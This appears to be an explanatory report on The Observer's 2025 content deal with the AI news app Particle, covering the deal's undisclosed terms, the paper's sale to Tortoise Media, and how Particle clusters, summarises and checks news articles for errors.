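# The Observer's deal with the AI news platform Particle

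## The agreement of October 2025 and the terms needed to follow it

On 23 October 2025 The Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, and Particle, an American app that summarises the news with AI, announced a partnership. Particle would include Observer journalism in its summaries and let users read whole Observer articles in the app. Both companies described The Observer as Particle's first UK partner. Particle published the news on its blog, and InPublishing's *The Observer partners with Particle News* carried the newspaper's version in nearly the same words. Tobitt (2025), in *The Observer signs deal to appear on AI news platform Particle* for the trade title Press Gazette, called the agreement a commercial partnership, but neither company used the word "commercial".

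The Observer, founded in 1791, is the world's oldest Sunday newspaper. It belonged to the Guardian's owner from 1993 until April 2025, when Tortoise Media, a much younger and smaller news company, took it over. ABC News' *World's oldest Sunday newspaper, the UK's Observer, sold* described its online presence under the old owner as very much secondary to the Guardian's, so its own website was only about six months old at the time of the Particle deal.

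Particle is the work of Sara Beykpour and Marcel Molina, who had both spent years at Twitter. Their app came out in the United States in November 2024 and was available worldwide by the time of the Observer deal. It is an AI news aggregator: a service that gathers many publishers' reports and uses AI to group, rank and summarise them. Tobitt reported that the company had raised $10.9 million in 2024 from investors including Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns Politico and Business Insider. (Particle Media, which owns the news app NewsBreak, is a different company.)

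Alice Sandelson, The Observer's strategic partnerships director, said the deal would help "to bring Observer journalism to new digital audiences" and give readers more ways to access the paper's news, investigations, culture and style coverage. Beykpour, Particle's chief executive, said the company wanted to work with trusted publications to give its users high-quality information, and to use AI "in a way that works for publishers, journalists, and readers". These are press-release statements and shouldn't be given much weight, but notably neither executive mentioned revenue.

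Particle also said it wanted more readers in the UK and beyond, and that leading international publishers were the way to get them. The partners it named were all American: Time, the Los Angeles Times, Fortune and, most recently, The Atlantic. It left out the news agency Reuters, with which it had signed its first publisher deal in June 2024, as well as Newsweek and the San Francisco Chronicle, which Twipe's *Particle* (2025), an interview with Beykpour, lists as partners. The nearest precedent for the Observer deal is probably the July 2025 deal with The Atlantic, under which Particle also offered the publisher's full articles inside the app. With that deal, Particle added a feature called Long Reads, which suggests longer pieces to people who have just read a summary. The companies did not mention Long Reads in the Observer announcement.

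### What a reader of the app sees

Suppose The Observer spends four months investigating a chain of care homes and reports on a Sunday morning that managers at 12 of the homes falsified staffing records. By lunchtime, two broadcasters and a rival newspaper have reported the regulator's response.

Particle groups the four articles into what it calls a story, a single page that combines several publishers' reports of the same event. The page begins with an overview, a summary written by AI. For example, Particle's story *Guardian Media Group in Talks to Sell The Observer to Tortoise Media* has a headline, a one-sentence sub-headline and a bulleted list headed "Overview", with a bullet each for the newspaper's history, the prospective buyer and the money on offer. For the care homes, the bullets might cover the falsified records, the regulator's statement and the company's denial. Someone who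 stops there learns the main finding in well under a minute without reading a sentence by an Observer journalist.

This is the first of the two agreed uses, and it carries a risk of error. If the overview gave the number of homes as 21, that would be a hallucination, a statement in AI-generated text that its source material does not support, and it would appear directly above The Observer's name.

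The source articles appear below the overview. Beykpour told Twipe in March 2025 that each one carries the publisher's branding and the author's byline and photograph, and that a small gold icon marks the articles that open inside Particle. The care-home investigation would have a gold icon under that design, and a tap would open the full text, perhaps 5,000 words, in the app. This second use is native reading, which means reading a publisher's full article inside another company's app instead of on the publisher's site.

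Tapping an article without the icon opens it on the publisher's own website. Visits that come from links on another service are called referral traffic, and publishers value them because visitors can see their advertisements and subscription offers. Native reading produces no referral traffic, because people read the whole investigation, under The Observer's name, without leaving Particle.

### What "first UK partner" means

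Other British publishers appeared in Particle before The Observer did. The day before the announcement, Tobitt found the app showing links to Sky News, The Independent and Pink News beside its summaries of major stories. Particle only linked to those three, whereas it had a licence from The Observer.

Particle can link to a publisher's page without a contract. A content licence is a contract that lets a company use a publisher's work in stated ways, usually for payment. According to the newsletter News Machines, Particle generally pays the publisher for a private feed of its articles, summarises them with AI, links back to the originals and lets its users open them in the app. Particle also highlights partners' links in gold and positions them better than the rest, according to MediaPost's *New Firm Is Offering To Help Publishers Maximize Their Content With AI*. So "first UK partner" means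 the first UK publisher with an agreement of this sort.

According to Beykpour, the articles listed under an overview are the ones it draws on. If that was true of the links Tobitt saw, Particle was already summarising reports by British publishers it did not count as partners. Tobitt did not report whether it was, but doing so would fit the company's position. ETCentric's *Particle Launches AI News App That Summarizes in Quick Hits* (2024) reported at the launch that Particle holds that its summaries do not violate the copyright of the publishers whose news it uses. On that view, the first half of the Observer agreement, inclusion in overviews, gave Particle little that it thought it needed permission for. The second half clearly did require permission, since putting a newspaper's complete articles in one's own app is ordinary republication.

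This also fits what Beykpour had said a year earlier. Nicoud (2024), in *Particle*, an article for the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA, noted that Beykpour would not disclose what the company's partnerships entailed or whether they shared revenue. She did say they could offer publishers a larger audience and users full articles in the app, which is roughly what The Observer and Particle announced.

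### Training use and retrieval use

Publishers' text can enter an AI system at two quite different moments, and a licence may cover one of them, or both.

Training use is using text to build or adjust an AI model. The developer runs a vast amount of text through the model and changes its internal numbers, little by little, until it gets better at predicting what comes next. If the care-home investigation were in that text, it would leave a faint trace in those numbers, mixed in with the traces of millions of other documents. Nobody can later take it out the way one deletes a file. When the Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025, it therefore asked for the destruction of the models that used its work, according to Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026), a running list of lawsuits and deals. (The two sides have since settled.)

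Retrieval use means giving text to an already trained model when it writes a summary or answer. Software fetches the four care-home articles and passes them to the model with an instruction to summarise them, and the model writes the bullets. This does not change the model, so if The Observer cut off its feed on a Monday, Particle could not use the feed for Tuesday's overviews. Because the software records which articles it fetches, it can also link to them, which is hard to do for material a model learned from in training. Lawyers and engineers often call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Another common name is "grounding".

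Some publishers have said publicly which uses they agreed to. Press Gazette reports that the French newspaper Le Monde let Perplexity, an AI search company, use its articles to answer questions but not to train AI models, while the New York Times let Amazon do both. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Google's offers to British publishers list the uses separately, including training, grounding and Google's AI Mode.

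In the Observer agreement, inclusion in overviews is retrieval use. Native reading need not involve an AI model, since the app just displays the article. Neither company mentioned training, whereas Le Monde explicitly ruled it out. A reasonable guess is that the Observer deal excludes training too, because Particle's business is summarising today's news, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in such contracts.

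### What the companies did not disclose

The two companies left six matters open: training, the price, the length of the agreement, whether it is exclusive, how it treats articles behind a paywall, and what happens to data about readers.

Particle probably pays The Observer something, based on the account in News Machines, but neither the amount nor the form of payment is public. It could be a flat fee for access, in which case the care-home investigation would earn The Observer the same whether ten people opened it or a hundred thousand. Or it could be usage-based payment, which rises with how often people read the publisher's work or an AI system cites or draws on it. Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror, chose usage-based payment in its 2026 deal with Amazon, and its chief executive told staff that it gave the company more control and more visibility. Rebecca Ozarow, who runs Particle's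 partnerships, said in News Machines that many publishers did not know how to price their work for this kind of use.

The paywall question has become more pressing since the announcement because The Observer launched digital subscriptions at the end of November 2025, about five weeks after the deal, as its chief customer officer, Jack Riley, recounted in MediaCat's *The Observer*. If Particle's free app shows the full text of articles that The Observer charges for on its own site, the partnership competes with the subscription. The contract may well deal with this, for instance by leaving subscriber-only articles out of the feed or delaying them, but neither company has said whether it does.

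When someone reads an Observer article in Particle, Particle, rather than the newspaper, can record it. The app's developer, whose legal name is Mina Labs, states on the App Store that it may collect location, contact details, identifiers and usage data and link them to the user's identity. It is unknown how much of this, if any, The Observer receives. A newspaper trying to build up subscriptions would want to know at least which of its articles people finish. The Media Copilot likewise says that in AI licensing generally, the publisher gets paid and the platform keeps the interface, the data and the relationship with the reader.

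None of the six terms seems to have been made public since. Asked in 2026 how The Observer deals with AI companies, Riley said it was open to partnerships but "not willing to give it away". This suggests that Particle pays in some form, but he gave no terms. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 The Observer joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences. No terms of the Particle deal emerged then either.

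Undisclosed terms are normal in this market. Ponsford describes the deals that Google is offering to most major UK news publishers as confidential, and Reuters has said the same of its own AI contracts. When a price does become public, it is often because a reporter found it out. The Wall Street Journal, for example, reported that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The Observer's deal is presumably far smaller, and no one appears to have reported a figure.

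There is also no second contract to compare the Particle agreement with. Tobitt noted in October 2025 that The Observer had not announced a deal with any other AI company, such as OpenAI or Perplexity. Its former owner, Guardian Media Group, announced a content partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, two months before The Observer changed hands. Press Gazette's list of AI deals still showed none for The Observer at the end of May 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Particle agreement.

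## The Observer's sale and its first months as a separate business, 2024–2025

The Observer launched its first dedicated website on 25 April 2025, more than 230 years after its first issue. Its articles had previously appeared on the Guardian's site, which Guardian Media Group kept, along with the archive, when it sold the newspaper to Tortoise Media that month. Tortoise acquired a famous name, a Sunday print business and part of the staff, but it had to build an online readership almost from scratch. That is probably why an outside news app appealed to it six months later.

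### Why the paper was for sale

Guardian Media Group belongs to the Scott Trust, a company that exists to keep the Guardian financially and editorially independent. People disagreed about whether the Trust owed The Observer, the group's Sunday paper, the same protection. When the group bought The Observer in 1993, the Trust's chairman, Hugo Young, said its safeguards would extend fully to the paper. According to the minutes of a meeting that year, he also told fellow members that they couldn't view it in the same light as the Guardian. Ponsford, in *Former Scott Trust member speaks out over plan to sell Observer*, quoted Mike Unger, a Trust member at the time, as recalling that The Observer was then losing £12 million a year and that management proposed to sell it if it did not recover within three years. The group kept the paper for 32 years, although it considered closing it in 2009.

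Print sales fell from 136,656 copies a week in July 2021, the last figure the group published, to a trade estimate of about 100,000 by late 2024. The Media Leader's *Observer launches digital subscription service with new website and app* reports that the paper contributed £3.4 million to the group in the year to August 2024, before shared costs, and that the group's chief executive, Anna Bateson, had warned staff the paper would be losing money within three years. Leaving out shared costs makes a large difference, because The Observer relied on the Guardian for its website and for much of its sport, business and foreign news.

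James Harding, a former editor of The Times and director of news at the BBC, founded Tortoise in 2018 to do slow journalism. It became known mainly for podcasts and investigations. Tortoise approached the Guardian's parent company in 2024. On 17 September the parent company told staff that the two companies were in formal talks and that Tortoise planned to invest £25 million in The Observer, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian parent company in talks over potential sale of Observer newspaper* (2024). Three days later the research firm Enders Analysis, in *The Guardian streamlines* (2024), called The Observer a tidy option for divestment because it was most clearly defined in print.

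### The arguments and the strike

The sellers argued that The Observer would continue to decline if they kept it. Charles Gurassa, the group's chair, made this argument in an open letter, reproduced in Ponsford's *Guardian chair says Tortoise deal will end 'inevitable decline' of Observer*. He wrote that the group's overwhelming priority was the Guardian, so The Observer had fallen behind online, with a loyal but shrinking print readership and little recognition among younger people. He said a new owner would give it money and management attention.

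Tortoise said more bluntly that the Observer's Sunday sales had fallen by 70% in 15 years, its staff had shrunk by more than 60%, and its journalism appeared "briefly and unloved" on the Guardian's website. It thought the paper would probably close.

The journalists objected above all to the buyer. Tortoise had lost more than £20.3 million between 2019 and 2023, and about 70 Observer employees would move to it from a group with an endowment of well over £1 billion. They doubted that £25 million would fill the gaps in sport, business and foreign coverage, and they thought the sale was going too fast. Byline Times (2024) agreed that £25 million was too little and estimated that The Observer would need closer to £100 million to become a true competitor.

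Gurassa conceded a lot to the staff, because the neglect he described was the group's own choice. But it was still a reason to sell, since Observer journalists had little reason to expect investment from an owner whose chair said it would put the Guardian first.

By 1 October staff at both titles had passed a vote of no confidence in the Scott Trust. *Guardian strike* (Ponsford, 2024) reports that about 400 of some 500 union members voted in the strike ballot that followed, and 93% of those voting backed a walkout. Tortoise replied that most of the voters did not work on The Observer and that the deal did not directly affect them. An insider at The Observer told Ponsford that support for a walkout was, if anything, stronger there.

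More than 500 journalists walked out on 4 December 2024. *On the picket line at Guardian* (Maher and Tobitt, 2024) described it as the first strike by Guardian and Observer journalists in 50 years. The Scott Trust's board approved the sale to Tortoise Media in principle at nine in the evening on the second day, when the strike was nearly over. The Guardian and Observer branch of the National Union of Journalists said it was outraged at the timing. The Trust's chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, told staff there had been no credible rival bid. Lawyers had made two approaches for anonymous clients without giving details, and the businessman Dale Vince was interested only if the Tortoise deal ran into trouble. Ponsford printed Sunde's email in full in *Scott Trust approves sale of The Observer to Tortoise Media*. A second 48-hour strike followed, and on 18 December the two companies announced that they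 had signed the deal.

### The price and the promised investment

Neither company disclosed the price. The Scott Trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025) records that the group sold The Observer for cash and shares on 22 April 2025, invested in Tortoise the same day, and ended up with a 9% stake. The Trust also took seats on Tortoise's main and editorial boards.

The £25 million was to cover five years, and its sources changed during the talks. In November 2024 a Tortoise spokesperson said that £20 million would be new investment and the other £5 million would come from profits Tortoise expected to make. By the time of the signing, the Scott Trust, the seller, had agreed to provide £5 million of the total. The other backers included Standard Investments and This Day, the foundation of the businessman and Labour donor Gary Lubner.

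The investment averaged £5 million a year, while the newspaper's annual revenue was about £16 million, according to *'The opposite of what Hitler would do' on better paper* (Ponsford, 2025). All of that revenue depended on the print edition. The investment could pay for a website and some new reporters, of whom Tortoise promised at least a dozen, but it was not enough to recreate the Guardian's foreign and sports desks.

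### What The Observer left behind

Between a third and a half of the 70 staff did not go to Tortoise. In February 2025, two sources told Ponsford that 46 names were on the transfer list (*Around one third of Observer staff 'taking redundancy' ahead of Tortoise transfer*). By April, the estimate of those not transferring was around half. Nobody from sport, business or international news moved across. *The Observer offers voluntary redundancy to all staff amid digital pivot* (HR Grapevine, 2026) reported that the paper offered voluntary redundancy to all 140 employees in March 2026, which makes the staff's fears about their jobs look better founded.

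The Guardian kept the archive, and Tortoise may use only a limited number of the old articles. This is a serious loss for a website, because old articles keep bringing in readers from search engines for years, and these presumably still bring them to the Guardian.

The Observer kept some ties to the Guardian after the sale. ABC News reported that Tortoise pays Guardian Media Group for print and distribution services, and for marketing through the Guardian, under a five-year agreement. Guardian staff also kept selling The Observer's advertising until the summer of 2025. The first advertising director on The Observer's own team left after a few days, and the paper did not appoint a chief commercial officer until September, when it hired Mike Duffy from Time.

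### The website, the app and the figures for 2025

The first site was free. Tobitt (2025), in *Tortoise plans for The Observer*, reported that it would publish eight to 12 stories a day and leave breaking news to others. Basia Cummings, the digital editor, was comfortable with The Observer being a "second read" that people turn to after seeing the headlines elsewhere. Over the summer the company used the site to collect registrations and newsletter sign-ups.

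Meanwhile, The Observer was building its permanent digital version. Jack Riley, the chief customer officer, told The Audiencers in *Inside The Observer's first digital subscription* that much of it had to be designed almost from scratch. Tortoise had systems for podcasts, events and members, but none for a newspaper's output. In about six months, the team built phone and tablet apps, a redesigned site, analytics and a paywall, and connected them to the Guardian's print systems and Tortoise's membership list.

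When The Observer introduced its paywall in late November 2025, a digital subscription cost £16 a month or £144 a year, with half off for under-35s, while a monthly contribution that gave access to the Guardian's app cost £12. Tortoise's target, first reported during the sale, was 100,000 digital subscribers. At the full annual price, that many subscribers would bring in £14.4 million a year, nearly as much as the newspaper's total revenue at the time of the transfer.

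The company gave no subscriber total for 2025. Its joint chief executive, Richard Furness, called the early numbers "really encouraging" in an interview with Tobitt (*Observer growth 'on plan' says co-CEO nine months after Tortoise takeover*), but he was speaking only weeks after the launch and had reason to sound pleased.

Ipsos iris, which measures online audiences in the UK, provides better evidence. The Observer reached 1.6 million people in June 2025 and 2.6 million in July, when it published an investigation questioning the truthfulness of the bestselling memoir *The Salt Path*. Total reading time rose from 5.1 million minutes to 13.3 million, or from about three minutes per person to five. Most of the new readers did not stay, and the audience in November was 1.7 million. That was higher than in September or October but well short of the 2.5 million needed to enter Press Gazette's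 list of the 50 biggest news sites in the UK.

Print held up reasonably well. The paper no longer publishes its circulation, but Furness said newsstand sales were falling by less than 10% a year, while the Sunday tabloids were down by about 20%. The cover price rose from £4 to £4.50 over the same period, so if Furness is right, newsstand income was about level or slightly up.

The Guardian was much larger online than The Observer. Guardian Media Group's *Annual report 2024/25* (2025) ranks it as the fifth most visited online news site in the world in April 2025, the month The Observer left, and reports 1.3 million recurring digital supporters.

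### The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI

Guardian Media Group announced its partnership with OpenAI on 14 February 2025, while the sale was going through. ChatGPT would give its 300 million weekly users access to the Guardian's reporting and extended summaries of it, with attribution and links. The group would also use ChatGPT Enterprise to develop tools for its staff and readers. The summaries are retrieval use, as described above. OpenAI did not mention training in the announcement, and neither company gave a price.

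It is unclear whether the OpenAI deal included Observer journalism. Guardian Media Group owned the paper on 14 February and for nearly ten weeks afterwards, and Observer articles appeared on the Guardian's website, so a licence for everything on that site would have included them. But OpenAI referred only to "the Guardian's editorial content" and did not name The Observer among the group's publications. The Scott Trust also described its AI partnerships as being for Guardian journalism. The group had signed the sale two months earlier, which gave it a reason to leave out a paper it was about to hand over.

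The group did not own what The Observer published after 22 April, so it could not have licensed that material without Tortoise's consent, and there is no sign that Tortoise gave it. The Guardian still owns the archive, and ChatGPT may well be able to draw on Observer articles from before the sale under a contract that The Observer's present owner is not party to. The public statements don't settle whether it can.

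### What an outside app could offer a publisher in this position

The Guardian already had a very large audience when it added ChatGPT as an outlet, whereas the Observer still needed people to notice that it existed online. Furness told Tobitt that many Guardian readers thought of the Observer as the seventh day of the Guardian, and the company was buying marketing space to change their minds. An app that showed people the Observer's articles every day, under the paper's own name, would help do this without an advertising budget. The app could also reach Americans, who were presumably most of Particle's users.

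The app also suited the paper's idea of itself as a "second read", since Particle's overview supplies the first. Harding's model for the paper's finances was The Atlantic, another Particle partner, which he said had gone from losing about $20 million a year to a small profit by reaching around a million subscribers, according to Global Player's *New Observer owner promises 'new day' for the paper after staff backlash*.

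The Observer also stood to lose less than most publishers. A publisher with a large website loses advertising income when readers stay in someone else's app, but The Observer's site was new and its income still came mostly from print.

The deal risked undermining the company's plan to turn anonymous readers into registered ones and registered ones into subscribers, because people can read an article in Particle without registering with The Observer. In Riley's early data, subscribers who used several parts of the product, such as the recipes, puzzles and podcasts, were much less likely to cancel. Someone who reads single Observer articles in Particle, alongside pieces from Time and Fortune, may never learn that these other features exist.

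Furness promised subscribers four or five stories a day that they could read only in The Observer. Letting people read full articles in Particle's app weakens that promise, especially for big investigations. The *Salt Path* investigation brought an extra million people to the site in July 2025, and the company has since called it the biggest single source of growth. If the Particle agreement had been in force that month, some of those people might have read the whole investigation in the app without giving The Observer their email addresses.

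## How Particle turns many reports into one summary

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, writes the overview at the top of a Particle story. Another AI step compares the text with the source articles before it appears in the app. Particle had no editorial staff when it launched, and its founders came from social media rather than newspapers.

### From Twitter to a news app

Sara Beykpour spent 11 years at Twitter, where she led the subscription service, Twitter Blue, and video products. Marcel Molina helped build the Retweet feature there and later worked on factory software at Tesla. They began trying out designs for a news app in late 2022, about when ChatGPT came out, and founded Particle in 2023. A Particle engineer using the pseudonym enduser (2025) recounted much of this history in *Show HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

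Particle raised $4.4 million in seed funding and then $10.9 million in a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Particle.News*. The American venture capital firm Lightspeed led the second round in June 2024, and Ev Williams, a co-founder of Twitter, also invested. Cooley, the law firm that advised Particle, said in *Particle Raises $10.9 Million Series A* (2024) that the money was for hiring, publisher partnerships and the American launch. Lightspeed wrote in *Understand more, faster* (2024) that language models could strip out bias and check facts. This was an investor's sales pitch, and Particle's later work on checking its own summaries suggests that fact-checking, at least, took some effort.

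Particle released its iPhone and iPad app in the United States on 12 November 2024. It opened the app to users in Britain, Canada and India in mid-April 2025, so British readers could use it six months before the Observer deal. A full website followed in May 2025. Until then, the site had only a few of the app's features, and enduser called it a stopgap.

### Collecting and grouping the articles

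Suppose five outlets cover the story in the earlier care-home example. The Observer publishes its investigation on Sunday morning, and by the evening two broadcasters and a rival newspaper have reported that the regulator will inspect all 12 homes. On Monday, the news agency Reuters reports that the chain's chief executive has resigned.

The Observer and Reuters are partners, so their articles would reach Particle directly. Particle subscribes to Reuters' newswire, while other partners supply text through APIs, which let one company's software request data from another's. Nicoud reported in 2024 that Particle also worked with TollBit, a platform publishers use to charge AI companies for access.

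Particle has no contract with the other three outlets in the example. It presumably reads their public web pages, but it doesn't seem to have explained how it gets the text.

People at Particle choose which outlets the software can use. When a Hacker News user complained that the app wasn't available in Australia, enduser replied that Molina was adding Australian news sources that morning. News Machines' *Particle's key product features* reports that the sources range from MSNBC to Fox News and Breitbart but exclude conspiracy theories and the extreme fringes. In June 2025, Media Bias Fact Check, an American site that rates news outlets, found that a Particle story on deportations drew on The Blaze, which the site rates poorly for accuracy. It rated Particle "Mostly Factual" because of such sources, although it knew of no fact check that Particle itself had failed.

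The software then has to recognize that the five articles cover one event. Beykpour told Twipe that a story is a cluster of articles about the same thing on the same day. Engineers usually build such clusters by converting each article into a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then grouping the articles whose lists are closest. Particle hasn't said whether it uses this method. Whatever the method, someone has to decide how similar articles must be to count as one story. If the threshold is too loose, last month's scandal at another care company ends up in the story, and if it is too strict, the regulator's announcement ends up on a separate page from the investigation that prompted it.

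Large events are harder to summarize. Beykpour gave the example of the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, which involved arguments about the government, the loss of homes and lives, and the environmental causes. One summary could not cover all of that well, and she said in March 2025 that the company was working on separating the parts.

A cluster can also change after publication. Particle's servers use Google Cloud's Pub/Sub, a messaging service in which one program posts a notice and any program subscribed to such notices starts its own task. In a system like this, the arrival of the Reuters article on Monday could trigger a new summary automatically.

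Because Particle summarizes groups of reports, an Observer exclusive that no other outlet picks up may not get an overview, and exclusives are what The Observer has promised its subscribers. "We don't summarize individual articles," Beykpour told IBM around the time of the launch. The care-home investigation gets an overview because four other outlets followed it up. One Hacker News user complained that the app as a whole seemed to favour events that many outlets reported, while the articles this user valued were mostly investigations, reviews and commentary that only one newspaper had. Long Reads partly solves this problem, because it suggests single articles.

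### Writing the overview

Once the articles are grouped, the language model summarises them. In June 2024, McKay reported in *Particle Raises $10.9M for its AI-Powered News Platform* that Particle used AI such as GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, and Particle has probably switched, but its help page on accuracy does not name its current model.

For the care homes, a first draft on Sunday evening might look like this:

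- Managers at 12 care homes falsified staffing records, an Observer investigation found.
- The regulator has closed all 12 homes.
- The company denies that it put residents at risk.

The second bullet is wrong, because the regulator has only announced inspections. It is a typical hallucination in that it fits the story and sounds like something a regulator might do.

Beykpour told Twipe that the software gives more weight to newer information when writing summaries. So the chief executive's resignation would probably move to the top on Monday. This makes sense for fast-moving news, but the newest article isn't always the most careful. If a broadcaster's hurried Monday update gave the number of homes as 20, the software could use that figure because it was newer, instead of the one The Observer spent four months establishing. Beykpour said Particle has other rules meant to keep summaries accurate,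 but didn't describe them.

Users can follow the publishers they like, but they cannot choose which sources go into the summary of a political story. Beykpour told Nicoud that Particle ensures those sources are varied to keep people from building their own filter bubbles.

Below the bullets, Particle adds quotations from the main people involved and links to documents and social media posts, all taken from the coverage. The care-home page might quote the head of the regulator and link to the inspection notice. This may be the most dependable part of the page, because a program can confirm a quotation by searching the source article for the exact words, while checking a paraphrase takes judgement. The source articles are listed next, with any from a publisher or journalist the reader follows at the top.

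### The Reality Check

Particle's help page on accuracy describes two automatic checks. The first is a set of "evals", tests that score an AI system's output against set criteria. The page does not list Particle's criteria. The second check, which Particle calls the Reality Check, compares every summary with its source material and looks for anything incorrect or misleading. If a summary fails, the model writes a new one and the software checks that too.

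*Particle's way to reduce errors in AI news reporting* (onut, 2025) quotes at length from a January 2025 blog post in which Particle explained the second check more fully. Every claim in a summary must be faithful to the sources, including their nuances, and the AI doing the checking must give evidence and reasoning for its verdict. In the care-home draft, it would find support for the first bullet in The Observer's article. For the second, it would find only articles about planned inspections, so it should fail the draft and explain why. The next draft might read "The regulator will inspect all 12 homes", which would pass.

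Requiring evidence lets an employee confirm a verdict in a minute by checking the article it points to, instead of having only a "fail" to work from. It may also make the verdict better, since the model has to find a passage that bears on the claim and can't just judge whether the claim sounds right.

In an example from Particle, the software had generated the headline "Los Angeles Wildfires Highlight Tensions Over Fire Department Budget Cuts". The check found that the articles supported this: the fire chief, Kristin Crowley, had criticised the cuts and said that they limited training and the department's ability to respond. But the headline failed because the articles also reported that the department's total budget had gone up, so it might oversimplify the matter. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025), which rebutted claims that the city's mayor had slashed the budget before the fires, put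 the overall increase at 7%.

This is a demanding standard, and many newspapers would have printed that headline. The judgement could also easily have gone the other way. According to the check's own reasoning, the headline captured the essence of the situation, and a language model may judge the same borderline case differently a second time.

A page that Particle did publish about the same fires shows how much depends on such judgements. *LAFD Faces Criticism Over DEI Priorities During Record-Breaking Wildfires* describes $17.4 million in budget cuts as a further strain on the department's capacity to respond. None of its five bullets mentions that the total budget rose, the fact that undermined the headline in Particle's example.

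The check may have missed this, or Particle may have published the page before the check was working as described. It may also be that none of the articles in that cluster mentioned the increase. In that case the check could not have caught the problem, because it tests whether a summary matches its sources, not whether the sources are right or complete. If all five outlets in the care-home example repeated a mistake of The Observer's, the overview would repeat it too and still pass the check.

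Other researchers have worked on the same problem. In *Why is this misleading?*, Liu, Finnie and colleagues (2023) studied how to detect AI-written headlines that the underlying news stories don't support, and explain what is wrong with them. They noted that such errors are infrequent and that people have to read carefully before they agree on one, which helps explain why a company would want software to make the first check. In *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes studied methods in which a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them, and uses the answers to correct it. Some of these methods use outside knowledge, which could in principle catch an error that all the sources share. The Reality Check, as Particle describes it, uses only the story's own sources.

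### What people do

Employees also check generated texts and remove or regenerate those that are wrong, according to Particle's help page, and users can report mistakes in the app. Particle doesn't say there what share of summaries employees check, or whether they do so before publication. Particle has a small staff and its feed changes all day, so a person is unlikely to read every overview before publication.

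Particle has added some editorial experience since the launch. Its July 2025 press release names an editorial and communications lead, and Rebecca Ozarow, who runs its partnerships, told News Machines that some of the team have backgrounds in journalism.

Particle has described one kind of human review in detail, the review of readers' questions. According to its *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, anyone can ask the app's chatbot about a story, and other readers may see the question and answer. AI flags questions that might break the community rules, for example by going off topic or trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Each flagged question goes to a group of employees on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and one of them decides whether other users can see it. They discuss unclear cases together. Particle's example was a question on a March 2025 story about Trump supporters' anger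 at the Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett. This moderation controls which questions are public but does nothing to make the answers correct.

Particle built the question feature for things the summary leaves out. According to enduser, answers come with citations and rest on evidence. The software therefore has to find supporting material before the model replies. Sometimes the story's own articles will be enough. But Make Tech Easier, in a favourable review of the app, suggested that someone reading about a new iPhone camera ask how Apple's approach differed from its competitors'. The articles in that cluster may well not cover this, and Particle has not made clear how far beyond them the chatbot looks. The reviewer advised double-checking any answer that seemed off.

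### What readers can change

Beykpour calls Particle's stories "liquid", meaning that readers can turn the same material into different forms. The standard form is the overview. "The 5 Ws" arranges the facts by who, what, when, where and why, and "Infobox" puts them in a table. "Explain Like I'm 5" uses simple language and often jokes, which might be less suitable for a story about neglected care-home residents than for one about a phone. Readers can also listen to a story in an AI voice or have it translated, which Beykpour told News Machines was the most requested feature. By April 2026, the App Store listing also included custom summary styles for paying subscribers.

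AI writes new text for each of these forms except the audio, so each can introduce new errors. A version of the care-home story written for a five-year-old is too simple to distinguish falsified records from proven neglect. On its help page, Particle promises a Reality Check for every summary, which should include these versions, though it doesn't discuss them separately.

Two tools deal with politics. "Opposite Sides" summarises how left-leaning and right-leaning outlets report the same story. The political spectrum chart places the outlets as bubbles on a line from blue on the left to red on the right, and the number and size of the bubbles show which side is covering the story more. The app displays a notice when the coverage is very lopsided. Beykpour wrote in her launch note on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, that how the media cover a story can matter as much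 as the story itself.

The chart works best in the United States, where Particle has the most data. British newspapers also have political leanings, but American categories don't fit them neatly. Readers may learn very little from the chart for a story carried by one Sunday paper, two broadcasters and a news agency.

Whether the software rates outlets or articles also matters. If it gives every article its publisher's rating, a conservative column in a liberal newspaper counts as liberal. In March 2025 Particle announced ratings for individual articles. The Los Angeles Times had begun to show these ratings on its own site, and AllSides, which also rates media bias, soon disputed them.

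### How Particle ranks the stories

Particle's *App Navigation* describes the app's two main feeds, where readers find the finished stories. "For You" ranks all the stories from roughly the last day by the user's interests, how new each story is, how fast it is gaining attention, and other signals that Particle doesn't name. Topics the user wants less of move down or disappear. "Explore" is the same kind of list but less personalized, and shows what Particle's users are reading most and what publishers are writing about most.

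Beykpour contrasts this with social media, where algorithms try to keep people scrolling. This is partly fair, since Particle sells no advertising and gains less from long sessions. But popularity still affects what both feeds show, which favours the big story of the day over the unusual one.

Some early users found the ranking poor. One wrote on Hacker News that the app kept showing sport after they had turned it off. Another liked the app but could not get rid of American domestic news, and wanted more local sources for readers in other countries. These few comments date from April 2025, just after the app opened outside the United States, and may no longer apply. But they show why a company looking for British readers would want a British newspaper.

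The timing is less helpful to The Observer, which is a Sunday newspaper. Beykpour told Twipe that the news in Particle was primarily sport on Saturdays and Sundays, and that the company was thinking about how to improve those days for people who weren't interested in sport. If weekends are still like that, an Observer investigation into care homes would have to compete with football results, though it would face less competition from political news.

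### How partners' articles differ

All five outlets in the example contribute to the same overview. Particle has published nothing to suggest that its model gives a partner's article more weight when writing the bullets. Most of the visible differences between partners and other outlets appear further down the page and in the feed.

| | The Observer, a partner | A broadcaster without a contract |
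|---|---|---|
| How the text reaches Particle | A feed from the publisher | Undisclosed, presumably the public web page |
| Link under the overview | Highlighted in gold | Plain |
| Place in the list | Prominent | Lower, unless the reader follows the outlet |
| Where the article opens | In Particle | On the broadcaster's website |
| Full article in the feed | Occasionally | Not reported |

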